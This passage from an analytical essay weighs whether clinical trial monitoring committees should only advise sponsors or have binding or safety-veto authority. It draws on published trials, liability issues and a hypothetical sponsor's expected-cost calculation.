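The sponsor acted much faster in an older trial, CHESS, which tested HA-1A, an antibody against a bacterial toxin, in patients with septic shock. An official told a public FDA meeting in 2001 that the company had been so sure the antibody worked that it considered a second trial unethical. In 1993 an interim analysis showed a strong trend towards more deaths on the antibody, which met the trial's stopping rules for both harm and futility, and the trial ended the next day.

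The company also suspended enrolment in another trial of the antibody, in children with a related infection, and asked the FDA to review the data and say whether it could resume. The agency preferred not to see interim results, so it suggested giving the figures from both trials to the monitoring committee and chose to rely on the committee's advice, which gave that advice the regulator's authority. The committee recommended continuing.

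These are the intervals for the trials with published dates:

| Trial | What the committee did | What the sponsor did | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | Interim analysis met the stopping rules, 1993 | Ended the trial | 1 day |
| ALLHAT, doxazosin group | Split vote, 6 January 2000 | Accepted a second panel's advice to stop, 24 January | 18 days |
| MOXCON | Advised stopping immediately, 16 February 1999 | Ended the trial, 11 March | 23 days |
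| Oestrogen-alone trial | Last review, with members divided, December 2003 | Stopped the pills, 2 February 2004 | 33 to 63 days |
| OPTIMA | Advised the company to consider stopping, 9 July 2020 | Ended follow-up, February 2021 | About 7 months |

The intervals measure different things. OPTIMA's patients were being followed and not put at new risk, so its seven months matter less than MOXCON's three weeks. In ALLHAT and the oestrogen trial the boards were divided, and the sponsors needed time to decide for themselves. Only MOXCON's interval measures how long a sponsor took to act on clear advice to stop for harm, and one trial can't show what is typical.

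There is also a delay between the decision to stop a drug and the moment patients stop taking it. ALLHAT's staff had drafted letters to doctors and patients before the January vote, but the trial's regional teams did not learn of the decision until a scheduled meeting on 3 February, 28 days after the vote. The public learned of it on 8 March.

Delay can also occur before a committee gives any advice. A trial at Dana-Farber/Harvard Cancer Center added a drug called daclizumab to standard treatment for a complication of stem cell transplants. The board preferred to see early results with the groups labelled X and Y, so that it wouldn't speculate about which treatment was which. In October 2002 there had been 13 deaths in group Y and 7 in group X, which could easily have been chance, and the board left the labels in place. Staff preparing figures for the next review, a year later, found 31 deaths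 in group Y and 16 in group X and alerted the board. It met by telephone on 1 October 2003, three weeks ahead of schedule but nearly a year after it had last looked at the deaths. The members asked which group was which, learned that the patients on daclizumab were dying faster, and at once recommended suspending enrolment.

### Why these disputes are public

No sponsor in this group of published cases flatly refused to stop a drug that its committee believed was killing people. Argos and Celsion continued their trials after findings of futility, and MOXCON's sponsors delayed but then stopped. Such refusals may have happened without being reported, because most communication between committees and sponsors never becomes public.

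Argos and Celsion had shareholders, who needed to know about advice that could destroy most of the company's value. A private company, or a large one with many products, might not have to announce that a committee wanted to end one of its trials. The oestrogen-alone trial, ALLHAT and the Alzheimer's trial involved NIH, which explained its decisions to the press. The casebook's editors chose its 29 examples largely from their own experience and contacts, and many come from heart disease. A sponsor that had behaved badly would have had little reason to help them.

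Even willing investigators have struggled to publish. MOXCON's researchers spent more than three years trying to get the full results into a journal. Five journals rejected the heart data from the Alzheimer's trial, mostly because the results weren't definitive or contradicted expectations. Trials in which the sponsor ignored the committee and the drug then failed quietly are probably even harder to publish than trials stopped early for harm.

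Accepted advice is even less visible, because there is no dispute to report and trial papers include little about committees' work. A committee that expects resistance might also soften its advice from "stop" to "consider stopping", and no record would show that it had wanted to advise stopping.

A sponsor that stops a trial too early may also never learn of its mistake, while one that continues too long usually will, though its patients bear the harm. Argos continued, and the later data could show that the decision was wrong. MOXCON's sponsors stopped the only study that could have shown whether the excess deaths would last.

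## The case for advisory authority

Most people who have written about whether monitoring committees should decide or advise think they should advise, although sponsors can be slow to act on the advice. MOXCON's sponsors took 23 days to act on clear advice to stop. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) reports the full findings of the DAMOCLES project, which reviewed the literature, surveyed trials and funders, studied four committees that had faced difficult decisions and interviewed experienced members. It describes the view that committees should only advise as "general, but not unanimous".

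That finding is about opinion. Nobody has compared how patients fare under advisory and binding committees, because no committee is known to have binding authority. The general view can therefore be judged only by the arguments for it.

### The sponsor is responsible for the trial

According to Grant and colleagues, the usual argument is that Tarn should decide whether its trial stops, because the law makes Tarn responsible for the trial and it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for somebody else's decision.

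Many trials follow this reasoning. *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns* is the protocol of an American trial in babies with opioid withdrawal. The trial's monitoring committee makes recommendations, and the directors of an NIH institute and an NIH research programme are responsible for any decision to alter or halt the study. The charter in *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)*, the protocol of a kidney transplant trial, leaves that decision to the investigators alone.

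The second step of the argument is doubtful, because a sponsor can be responsible for a trial without controlling every decision about it. If the FDA imposes a clinical hold, Tarn must obey it but is still responsible for taking its patients off the tablet safely, following them up and reporting any harms.

A defender of advisory authority could reply that FDA and the ethics committees work under public rules, which require them to give reasons. A monitoring committee is a handful of experts who meet in secret, and if its decision were final, Tarn would have nobody to appeal to. That is a good reason to make a binding committee explain itself and to let someone review its decisions, but a much weaker reason to make Tarn the reviewer.

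The responsibility argument is strong against full binding authority but fairly weak against a safety veto, which would only let the committee stop a trial. If the committee could order Tarn to continue a trial, Tarn might have to give patients a tablet that its own doctors thought was dangerous and then answer for the deaths, which would plainly be unfair. If the committee could only stop the trial, Tarn might lose a useful drug and a lot of money, but it would not have to give anyone the tablet against its own judgement.

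At least one protocol, *Strategies for Implementing GlobalConsent to Prevent Sexual Violence in University Men (SCALE)*, makes the board responsible for "making determinations" about whether the study should continue, change or stop, and leaves day-to-day management to the lead investigator and study team. But "making determinations" may be loose wording for making recommendations, as in the Dutch model protocol.

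### The sponsor knows things the committee doesn't

Whether to stop a trial depends on more than its results. Tarn may have run other trials of the same tablet, and it knows how many tablets it can supply and what FDA wants to see before approving them. The committee sees only one trial, so on this argument Tarn is better placed to make the final decision, even if the committee knows more about the deaths.

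Most of this information could reach the committee before it votes. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, summarise the views of a panel of experts from universities, companies and government. They expect open sessions to cover outside evidence about the treatment and the sponsor's dealings with regulators, as well as the conduct of the trial. In Tarn's case, the position would be roughly this:

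| What Tarn might know | Could it tell the committee in open session? |
|---|---|
| Results of its finished trials, including unpublished ones | Yes |
| Side effects in its other trials that are still running | Yes, as totals for both groups together |
| Results by treatment group in those trials | No, because Tarn shouldn't have them either |
| What FDA wants to see before approving the tablet | Yes |
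| A coming shortage of tablets | Yes |
| A plan to sell the company or cut its research budget | Yes, but it would probably prefer not to |

Only the other trials' monitoring committees have those trials' results by treatment group. Grant and colleagues found that committees rarely share such data. A committee may misunderstand another trial's figures without that trial's investigators to explain them, and nobody has settled what should happen if two committees disagree. Some experts would still share data on unexpected serious side effects. Tarn has no better access to the other trials' results than its committee does.

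A committee doesn't need to know Tarn's commercial plans to judge harm, because those plans affect whether the company can afford to finish the trial, not whether the tablet is killing people.

A better version of the argument is that Tarn can't know what is relevant until it hears the committee's concern. Suppose the committee sees 60 cases of apparent kidney failure on the tablet and 30 on placebo. A toxicologist at Tarn might remember an old study in which the tablet raised a blood marker of kidney damage without damaging the kidneys. Nobody would have thought to mention this at a routine meeting. A committee that stopped the trial without asking could make an avoidable mistake.

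This is a strong case for consulting Tarn before the decision becomes final, but Tarn would not need to make the decision. A committee with a safety veto could pause enrolment, give Tarn two days to respond and then decide.

### The sunitinib trial

If a committee only advises, the sponsor can correct its mistakes. The best-known example of what critics think was a mistake comes from a trial of Pfizer's cancer drug sunitinib (Sutent). The trial enrolled people with pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, a rare cancer of the pancreas's hormone-producing cells.

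*FDA Approval Summary* (Blumenthal, Cortazar and colleagues, 2012) gives the FDA reviewers' account of the trial. Pfizer planned to enrol 340 patients and give them either sunitinib or placebo. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died. Pfizer hoped to extend the median from 5.1 months to 7.6, a hazard ratio of 0.67. It planned a single interim analysis after 130 progressions or deaths and a final analysis after 260. It added a monitoring committee about eight months after enrolment began.

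At its third meeting, in February 2009, the committee recommended closing the trial. Only 73 events had occurred, 28% of the planned number. Pfizer agreed, and in March it told investigators to offer sunitinib to every patient. The committee had seen these figures for 154 patients, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Backs Sunitinib for Pancreatic Neuroendocrine Tumors*:

| | Sunitinib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
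| Cancer growth or death | 24 | 49 |
| Deaths | 5 | 15 |
| Severe adverse events | 20 | 28 |

The final data covered 171 patients and 81 events. When FDA staff went through the raw tumour measurements, they found that investigators had sometimes misapplied the criteria for growth and that Pfizer had mishandled some missing data. They were also worried about blinding, because sunitinib can change the colour of a patient's hair, and a doctor who guessed the treatment might read a scan more favourably. At FDA's request, Pfizer had two radiologists who didn't know the treatments read the scans again, with a third to settle disagreements. The three analyses gave these results:

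| Analysis | Median on sunitinib | Median on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 11.4 months | 5.5 months | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.66) |
| FDA staff | 10.2 months | 5.4 months | 0.43 (0.27 to 0.67) |
| Blinded radiologists | 12.6 months | 5.8 months | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.55) |

The radiologists and the investigators agreed in only 57% of cases, but that rate is normal in cancer trials, and the second reading showed no sign that the investigators had favoured the drug. All three analyses point to a real benefit, though its size is less certain. Healio's *ODAC approves indication for sunitinib in treatment of PNET* (2011) reports that FDA's staff noted that the early result had not crossed the trial's boundary for efficacy.

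The FDA put the question to its panel of outside cancer experts on 12 April 2011. The panel's chairman, Wyndham Wilson of the National Cancer Institute, criticised the monitoring committee's repeated early looks at the data and called the trial a bit of a "poster child for everything that should not have been done", BioWorld reported. He also said that stopping the trial may have helped the patients on placebo but was a disservice to everyone else with the disease, according to Pink Sheet's *ODAC Chairman Rebukes Pfizer, Data Monitoring Committee Over Sutent Trial Conduct*.

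The committee's chairman, the oncologist Robert Maki, told the panel that someone had to protect the patients on placebo. He had been "very upset" to see three times as many deaths among them as among patients on the drug. The panel voted 8 to 2 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, largely because patients had so few other treatments, and the FDA approved it in May.

Maki's concern was understandable, but a gap of 15 deaths to 5 is only a little over two standard errors, and it later narrowed. The hazard ratio for death rose from 0.41 in April 2009 to 0.59 that December and 0.74 in June 2010, when the confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.17 included 1, meaning no effect. Nobody can say how much of the first gap was chance, because 69% of the placebo patients eventually switched to sunitinib. Closing the trial caused only some of this switching, since the protocol already let patients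 switch once their cancer had grown.

The committee seems to have made a mistake, though a smaller one than Wilson suggested. Doctors got a drug that works, but with a poor estimate of how well. The least favourable end of FDA's interval, 0.67, is the effect Pfizer had hoped for, although the true uncertainty is larger because the interval isn't adjusted for the extra looks at the data.

### Why early results look better than they are

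Blumenthal and colleagues worried mainly that stopping the trial early had exaggerated sunitinib's effect. Stopping early for benefit tends to do this even when a trial has crossed its stopping boundary.

Suppose sunitinib's true hazard ratio was 0.67, as assumed in the trial's design. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events, which gives 0.23 after 73 events and 0.12 after 260. So about one trial in six would show a ratio of 0.53 or better by chance after 73 events, compared with 0.59 or better after 260. A committee that stops trials early for impressive results will therefore tend to stop those that overstate the benefit.

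An AIDS trial that Grant and colleagues describe shows how much an early result can change. It compared two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who couldn't take the standard treatment or had stopped benefiting from it. By August 1991, 39 patients on ddC had become sicker or died, against 19 on ddI (p = 0.009). The monitoring board's O'Brien-Fleming guideline called for a p-value of about 0.001 for stopping at that stage, and the board recommended continuing. A year later the count was 130 in each group, and the final relative risk was 0.93, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.18. If the board had stopped the trial in 1991, doctors would have thought ddI was about twice as good as ddC.

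The same board also resisted a tempting early result, as did the board of the Beta-blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested propranolol in 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack. The z-score for survival passed 2.2 in October 1979, but the board did not recommend stopping the trial until October 1981, when the score reached 2.82 and crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. By then 183 patients had died on placebo and 135 on propranolol. Waiting made the result more reliable, but some of the patients on placebo may have died because of the delay.

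Readers often can't tell which kind of committee oversaw a trial. In an editorial on trials stopped early for benefit, Pocock (2005) supported a review's complaint that some reports omitted the trial's planned size or the details of the interim analysis that led to stopping.

### Whether the sponsor corrects the mistakes

Committees clearly make mistakes, but this justifies advisory authority only if sponsors are good at spotting them. The sunitinib trial is awkward evidence for that. Pfizer was free to refuse the committee's advice to stop the trial, but accepted it. In *Sunitinib Becomes 2nd Pancreatic Cancer Drug to Gain FDA Panel's Support*, Kear (2011) reports that panel members questioned both Pfizer's decision and the committee's. She also reports that Pfizer's press release said the committee had halted the trial in the interest of patient safety. Pfizer had the final decision but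 publicly presented it as the committee's, which also weakens the argument from responsibility.

A sponsor has little reason to reject a committee's advice when the committee is too enthusiastic about its drug. When the committee believes the drug is harmful, the sponsor has every reason to reject the advice, whether or not the committee is right. Its refusals will therefore reflect its interests more than the committee's accuracy. And if the committee wrongly recommends continuing, the sponsor can't correct the mistake, because it hasn't seen the results.

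A more cautious sponsor could have asked the committee to wait for the planned analysis at 130 events. If the committee's decision had been binding, no sponsor could have done that, even one that understood what FDA would want. This seems a decisive objection to letting committees order a trial stopped for benefit. It doesn't apply to stopping for harm, which doesn't put a treatment on the market with an exaggerated claim of benefit.

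A safety veto would also have to be drafted carefully. In the sunitinib trial, Maki saw the placebo patients as the ones at risk, so he could have described a stop for benefit as a stop for safety. To prevent this, a charter would have to limit the veto to harm from the treatment under test.

### Members who decide may be sued

Members of a committee that makes decisions might face more lawsuits than members of one that gives advice. If so, good candidates might refuse to serve, or those who did serve might let the fear of being sued influence their decisions. Grant and colleagues found that payment for members should be too small to influence them, so members would be taking a large risk for little money.

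Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused them harm. Suppose Tarn's committee saw 136 deaths against 104 and recommended continuing, and a patient on the tablet died a month later. The patient's family could argue that the committee existed to protect people in the trial and should have acted as careful experts would. They would have more trouble showing that the committee caused the death, since Tarn might have refused advice to stop. The committee would lose that defence if it had the power to stop the trial itself.

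The difference is smaller than it looks, however. Tarn had no figures of its own, so the family could argue that Tarn relied entirely on the committee's reassurance. Advisory members are therefore already exposed to legal claims when they let a dangerous trial continue. Binding authority would add the risk of claims for closing a trial, because investors or employees who lost money would have only the committee to blame, although they might struggle to show that it owed them any duty.

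Few courts seem to have tested these arguments. Fleming and colleagues write, based on private reports, that several committee members had been sued or had to testify in the preceding decade. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* mentions cases that all ended in confidential settlements. In *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)*, the organisers of a network of child psychiatry trials at Duke University say they knew of no successful lawsuit but still found that the risk made it harder to recruit members. Duke's insurance generally didn't cover members from outside the university.

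Contracts often make matters worse. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and damages, and DeMets, Fleming and colleagues warned in 2004 that some committee agreements indemnified only the sponsor. The 2017 panel found these terms unacceptable:

| Term in some industry contracts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Members indemnify the sponsor | A member could end up paying the company's costs |
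| Members have cover only if they use the sponsor's lawyers | The lawyers' first duty is to the company, whose interests may conflict with the member's |
| No cover for negligence, and no rule about who judges it | The company could call the member negligent and refuse to pay |

Fleming and colleagues recommend that sponsors indemnify committee members unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, and let them choose their own lawyers. Government trials need a different arrangement because a US law, the Antideficiency Act, prevents NIH from indemnifying people who aren't its employees, so several institutes have arranged cover through contractors. Individual insurance would be the simplest solution, but insurers know so little about the risk that they would struggle to price it.

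Better contracts would address much of the liability argument, and committee members need them whether or not they have the authority to stop a trial. Some panel participants worried that generous liability cover would make committees reckless. Others replied that universities and companies routinely cover their employees, and car insurance covers careless drivers, without obviously making people less careful.

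Indemnities protect members only partly, and this matters more when a committee's decisions are binding. An indemnity can't restore the time and peace of mind a member loses to a lawsuit. A small company whose only drug has just failed may also have no money to honour its indemnity when its investors are looking for someone to sue. Legislators who gave committees a veto could avoid these problems by also protecting members who used it in good faith.

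### A committee that decides loses its distance

A monitoring committee is useful partly because it has no stake in the trial, and making decisions would give it one. Suppose Tarn's committee ordered a lower dose in March. In September it would have to judge whether the lower dose was working, and its members might be slow to admit that their own order had been a mistake.

A committee that ordered changes would also bring back the bias that confidentiality is meant to prevent, because the committee knows the interim results. If it ordered Tarn to add hospital admissions to the main outcome, the trial would be no more credible than if Tarn had seen the interim results and made the change itself. This is probably the best argument for having committees only advise on changes to a trial's design.

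The concern that a monitoring committee with the power to decide would have to defend its own decisions applies much less to stopping a trial. An ethics committee can withdraw its approval without running the trial, and a monitoring committee that ended a trial would have no later results of that decision to defend.

A defender might answer that even a narrow veto would change how sponsors treat their committees. Fleming and colleagues already complain that charters have become longer and more legalistic, and that some limit the number of meetings or restrict what the committee's reports may contain. If a committee could end a trial, Tarn would have more reason to choose accommodating members and spell out exactly when they could act, which might make the committee less independent. This risk is serious if sponsors keep the power to appoint members and negotiate charters, but it would matter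 much less if someone else did both.

Grant and colleagues identify two dissenters, Edward Korn and Richard Simon, who thought a monitoring committee "should make the decision" on any major change to a trial's design, after hearing from the investigators. One reason for this view is that the organisers may have a real or apparent conflict of interest over a major change, including stopping early. But Korn and Simon thought investigators were the best people to choose the date of the final analysis.

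They also accepted that investigators might sometimes redesign a trial to detect a smaller effect, provided that knowledge of the unblinded results had not influenced the choice. A committee that reads those results every six months would find that condition very hard to meet.

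## The case for binding authority

Few people have argued in print that a monitoring committee's decisions should bind the sponsor, so most of the case has to come from the reasons for having committees at all. Trials need them because sponsors have a stake in the outcome and can't safely look at the interim results, and because patients keep taking the drug while the sponsor decides what to do.

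### The sponsor's stake in the result

Anyone who stands to gain or lose from a trial is a poor judge of whether its results justify stopping it. Tarn stands to gain or lose a great deal, so on this argument it should not make that judgement.

Researchers have applied this reasoning to themselves. Susan Ellenberg, who led the drafting of FDA's guidance, told a public meeting in 2001 about the University Group Diabetes Project, a trial of diabetes drugs in the 1960s. Its investigators noticed early that more patients on one of the drugs were dying of heart disease, and they weren't sure what to do. By her account, they wanted "outside experts who are not invested in the trial" to take a fresh look.

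A sponsor can have a very large financial stake in a committee's recommendation. Robert Levine, a professor of medicine at Yale, told the same FDA meeting that a monitoring committee he sat on had recommended that a company stop a trial for futility. The company's directors held an emergency meeting at 11.30 that night and announced the news just before the stock market opened. The shares fell 33% in the first hour.

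Public sponsors and academics have interests too. The cardiologist Robert Califf said at the meeting that some people monitor a trial to steer it towards the result they need. He had seen this mostly among company executives, but sometimes among people at NIH who wanted a particular answer for public health. In PRISM-PLUS, a heart trial that Grant and colleagues mention, the committee recommended stopping one of three treatment groups because of its high death rate. The company agreed, but the lead investigator said publicly that stopping was wrong.

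However, a stake doesn't always favour continuing. If Tarn's tablet is killing people, the company faces lawsuits and would waste money by finishing a trial of something it can't sell. In I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), the cardiologist Robert Harrington says investors who want results can press investigators to stop a trial and look at the data. Another expert in the article thinks sponsors are far more likely to compromise a trial's publication than its monitoring.

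At the FDA meeting, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming compared committee members to judges, whom everyone wants to be independent. Judges' rulings are binding, but independence doesn't require that power, since an expert witness should also be unbiased and only advises. Tarn's conflict of interest is a good reason not to give it the last word, but it doesn't show that the committee should have it. Giving the last word to an independent arbiter or an ethics committee would avoid the conflict equally well.

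### The sponsor's dilemma

Ideally, only the committee's members have seen the unblinded results, but *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes their role as "purely advisory". The final decision therefore belongs to someone who hasn't seen those results.

When the committee recommends stopping, Tarn can accept the advice without looking at the results, which in effect leaves the decision to the committee. Or Tarn can look at the results and judge for itself. Looking does little damage if Tarn then stops the trial. If Tarn continues, the managers who looked should take no part in later decisions about the trial, according to *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*. At a small company, they may be the only people senior enough to make those decisions. Looking therefore does the most damage when Tarn rejects the committee's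 advice.

The first large trial of HA-1A, the antibody that later failed in CHESS, shows what can go wrong when a sponsor sees the results and keeps running the trial. An official told the FDA meeting that the company's vice president for research attended the committee's closed session when two thirds of the data were in. The company then sent FDA a new analysis plan, which the vice president had signed off, and said it had not seen the data. The plan moved the main comparison of deaths from 28 days to 14 days. The published result had a p-value of 0.012, but FDA's best analysis gave 0.6. FDA would have turned the drug down anyway because the trial had not succeeded, but the episode made people doubt the data.

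Grant and colleagues point out that a committee that only advises has to show the sponsor enough data to judge its advice, while a committee that decides can keep the data to itself. With binding authority, the remaining patients could finish the trial without anybody outside the committee knowing the results.

Tarn can test the advice without seeing any figures, which makes the dilemma less strict. It can ask whether the vote was unanimous, or whether the committee has allowed for a country that reports deaths late. It can also ask outside experts to look at the data for it, as the NIH institute did in ALLHAT. If those experts advise continuing, nobody who runs the trial has to know the results.

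A speaker from the audience at the FDA meeting suggested instead that sponsors should sometimes see safety results by treatment group throughout a trial, because they are ultimately responsible for patients' safety. Fleming replied that a sponsor who knows the risks can infer a lot about the overall balance of benefit and risk, and that deaths may count in assessing both. In Tarn's trial, deaths are the main measure of whether the tablet works, so the safety figures would reveal the result.

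Most sponsors seem to follow their monitoring committees' recommendations. Grant and colleagues cite a survey of North American networks that run trials jointly, in which only one of the 11 that replied knew of any case where someone had overruled a committee's decision to stop or change a trial. If refusals are that rare, binding authority would change little in most trials, so supporters can call it a small step and opponents can call it unnecessary. The disagreement is about the few cases in which a sponsor would refuse.

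### The cost of waiting

While Tarn deliberates, patients continue to take the tablet and new patients join the trial. Supporters of binding authority argue that the trial should stop as soon as the committee says so, because the patients put at risk by delay have no part in the discussion. MOXCON's sponsors enrolled nearly 300 more people in the 23 days after the board advised them to stop.

Sponsors can move much faster than that. Levine's company assembled its directors within hours because it had to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Investors learned of the committee's advice by the next morning. Sponsors face no comparable deadline to protect patients when a committee reports harm.

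Still, this is an argument for acting quickly, and a rule that Tarn must pause enrolment when it receives the advice would achieve much of that. Pausing treatment for patients already in the trial is harder, because stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous.

Acting quickly can also be a mistake. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol in 16,000 heart attack patients. Early on, there were more deaths on atenolol by two standard deviations, evidence about as strong as 136 deaths against 104 in Tarn's trial. The board did not recommend stopping, and atenolol eventually reduced deaths by 15%. A board that stopped trials at the first nominally significant sign of harm would have lost a useful drug. But this board was free to recommend stopping and chose to wait, so the trial is also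 evidence that committees can be patient.

### What patients agreed to

A patient in Tarn's blinded trial can't tell whether the tablet is causing harm, so she depends on someone else to watch for it. If she joined because an independent group would protect her, a company that overrules that group has broken its agreement with her.

The weak point in this argument is that the patient may never have heard of the committee, and she can't have relied on a promise that nobody made to her. Norman Fost, a paediatrician who chaired an ethics committee at the University of Wisconsin, told the FDA meeting in 2001 that consent forms almost never mentioned monitoring committees, though forms may have improved since.

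Fost wanted consent forms to explain what the committees do. An honest form for Tarn's trial would say that independent experts will check the results, and that if they advise stopping because the tablet appears to be killing people, the company may continue anyway. Many patients would probably hesitate to sign. A sponsor embarrassed to print that should ask whether it needs the power to refuse. But a sponsor could print it and let patients decide, so the argument from consent supports openness about who decides more clearly than it supports a binding committee.

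### A veto limited to harm

The arguments from delay and consent are strongest when the committee thinks the treatment is hurting people. A safety veto would bind Tarn only in that case, which avoids the main problems with letting a committee stop a trial for benefit or redesign it. The sponsor would still decide whether to stop a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. The sponsor pays for continuing such a trial, although patients may still have to put up with side effects.

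The veto fits a case such as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which DeMets, Pocock and Julian also describe. Doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing they prevented sudden death after a heart attack. With less than a fifth of the expected deaths recorded, 56 patients had died on two of the drugs and 22 on placebo (p = 0.0006). The steering committee accepted the board's advice to stop. If its members had trusted the drugs more than the data and rejected that advice, there would have been little justification for letting the trial continue.

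Some trial documents already come close to giving the monitoring board a veto. *Lithium carbonate in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients homozygous for the C-allele*, the protocol of a trial in a fatal nerve disease, says that the board "may decide to prematurely terminate the trial for safety" if serious side effects are significantly more common in one group or if the disease is progressing faster on lithium. But the same passage says the board makes recommendations to the sponsor, so neither the board nor the sponsor could rely on it in a dispute.

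A real veto would need more careful wording, including on who defines harm. In *Suvorexant for alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder*, another trial protocol, the board can recommend stopping for safety, but the study team sets the final criteria for that recommendation. If the sponsor or investigators set the threshold for a veto, they could set it so high that the committee could never use it.

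A fixed statistical threshold would also be too rigid a basis for a veto. CARET tested whether beta-carotene and vitamin A prevented lung cancer in 18,314 smokers and people exposed to asbestos. At the second interim analysis, lung cancer was 28% more common on the supplements (p = 0.02), which did not meet the trial's criteria for stopping. But a Finnish trial had recently found more lung cancer on beta-carotene too, and CARET's monitoring committee recommended ending the treatment. The committee could not have used a veto tied to the stopping criteria, so a binding veto would have to depend on its judgement of all the evidence, with written reasons.

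### When harm and benefit both grow

A veto is much harder to apply if a drug helps and harms the same patients. Milrinone improved heart function and exercise ability in people with heart failure. In the PROMISE trial, the board saw deaths on milrinone gradually exceed deaths on placebo. DeMets and colleagues write that patients might accept a higher risk of dying in return for a much better daily life, and that the board would have ended the trial sooner without that possible benefit. It waited until the deaths crossed the boundary for harm. By the end, 168 of 561 patients had died on milrinone and 127 of 527 on placebo. At the placebo group's death rate, about 33 fewer milrinone patients would have died.

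A safety veto lets a board stop a trial that the sponsor wants to continue, but it would not have prevented those deaths, because the board itself chose to wait. The board of VEST, a trial of another heart failure drug, made a similar choice. In a small earlier trial, 13 patients had died on the drug and 33 on placebo. VEST's board continued after a benefit had become extremely unlikely, partly to find out whether the drug was harmful. In the end, 292 patients died on the higher dose and 242 on placebo, in groups of almost equal size. DeMets and colleagues are right that continuing gave a more definitive answer, but it also exposed patients on the higher dose to that harm.

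Suppose Tarn's second interim analysis shows 215 deaths on the tablet and 265 on placebo, with 90 cases of kidney failure on the tablet and 30 on placebo. The committee votes three to two to stop for harm. If any serious harm triggers the veto, three people could end the trial of a tablet that is saving lives. If only net harm triggers it, the committee has to decide whether 60 more kidney failures on the tablet are worse than 50 more deaths on placebo. The committee is the only group that has both numbers, but its members are no better qualified than Tarn to say what patients would prefer.

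The patients are best placed to answer. The committee could have the power to pause enrolment and require Tarn to write to everyone in the trial about the kidney risk, so that each could decide whether to stay. Fost told the FDA meeting that one of his committees had insisted on new consent from almost 10,000 people halfway through a study, after outside evidence revealed a major risk. Some of Tarn's patients would leave, which would weaken the trial, but the letter need not reveal who was dying. A veto over the whole trial makes most sense when the harm is not offset by a comparable benefit.

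### When the committee wants to continue

Sometimes the monitoring committee wants to continue a trial that the sponsor wants to stop. Grant and colleagues describe a trial of steroids for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In 1985 the results reached the boundary for concluding that steroids made no difference to deaths. But among 51 patients with one type of bloodstream infection, deaths were 75% lower on steroids, and the monitoring committee wanted to see whether that trend would last. The department's evaluation committee ended the trial, noting that the trend rested on only eight deaths.

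The evaluation committee had not invited the monitoring committee to the meeting where it heard the results. The monitoring committee appealed, but two anonymous outside reviewers agreed with the evaluation committee that the trial should close because it had met its stated objective. The reviewers were probably right, since eight deaths in a subgroup is very little evidence, but the evaluation committee should have heard the monitoring committee's case before deciding.

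A sponsor can also have a financial reason to stop a trial. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, explains that a company testing one drug for two diseases may set the stopping boundaries in the less profitable trial to make it more likely to stop for lack of benefit. The patients in that trial would have taken risks for an answer the company no longer wanted to pay for.

Even so, a rule that forced Tarn to continue would be very hard to enforce. Tarn can obey an order to stop by withdrawing the tablet safely and following up its patients. An order to continue would require it to keep making tablets, paying 100 hospitals and collecting data for years, possibly after running out of money. Its doctors could also defeat the order by refusing to enrol anyone, as Grant and colleagues point out. A more realistic rule would require a sponsor that stops against its committee's advice to pay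 for final visits, finish the analysis and publish the results. The Medical Research Council did only part of this when it closed WISDOM.

### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation shows when binding authority would do better than letting the sponsor refuse. Let p be the chance that a refused recommendation to stop was right. Let H be the cost of wrongly continuing and C the cost of wrongly stopping. If the sponsor refuses, the expected cost is p × H. If the committee's decision binds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Binding authority does better when

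p/(1 − p) > C/H

Suppose Tarn's experts believed before the trial that the tablet had a 60% chance of cutting deaths by a fifth, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of raising deaths by 31%. Suppose also that a working tablet would save 2,000 future patients before another company produced a substitute. The committee could recommend stopping at the first planned look, with 136 deaths on the tablet and 104 on placebo, or much earlier, with 25 deaths against 14, the numbers MOXCON's board first saw. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence arrives, gives the chance of harm in each case.

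| | 136 deaths against 104 | 25 deaths against 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tablet is harmful (p) | 74% | 41% |
| Lives lost by wrongly continuing until the next planned look (H) | 32 | 27 |
| Chance that the tablet works, if it isn't harmful | 1.25% | 31.5% |
| Expected lives lost by wrongly stopping (C) | 25 | 630 |
| p/(1 − p) | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| C/H | 0.8 | 23 |
| Better arrangement | Binding | Advisory |

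After 240 deaths, the tablet almost certainly doesn't work, so Tarn would lose little by stopping even if the committee were wrong about the harm. After 39 deaths, the tablet still has a reasonable chance of working, and the committee would have to be about 96% sure of harm before binding authority did better than advisory authority.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a working tablet would save 2,000 future lives. If it would save more than about 7,000, advisory authority would do better in both cases. The calculation also counts a future patient's death the same as a trial participant's. Most of the writers whom Grant and colleagues reviewed say that a committee's first duty is to the people in the trial. If only participants' lives count, C falls to less than one life in the first case and about 24 in the second, which makes the choice close in the second case.

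The calculation omits the option of a short pause, which would often be better than either stopping for good or continuing until the next look. It also applies only to the recommendations that Tarn would refuse. Tarn would accept the obvious ones, and it might refuse others because it knew of a real flaw in the data, so p is probably lower for refused recommendations than for recommendations in general.

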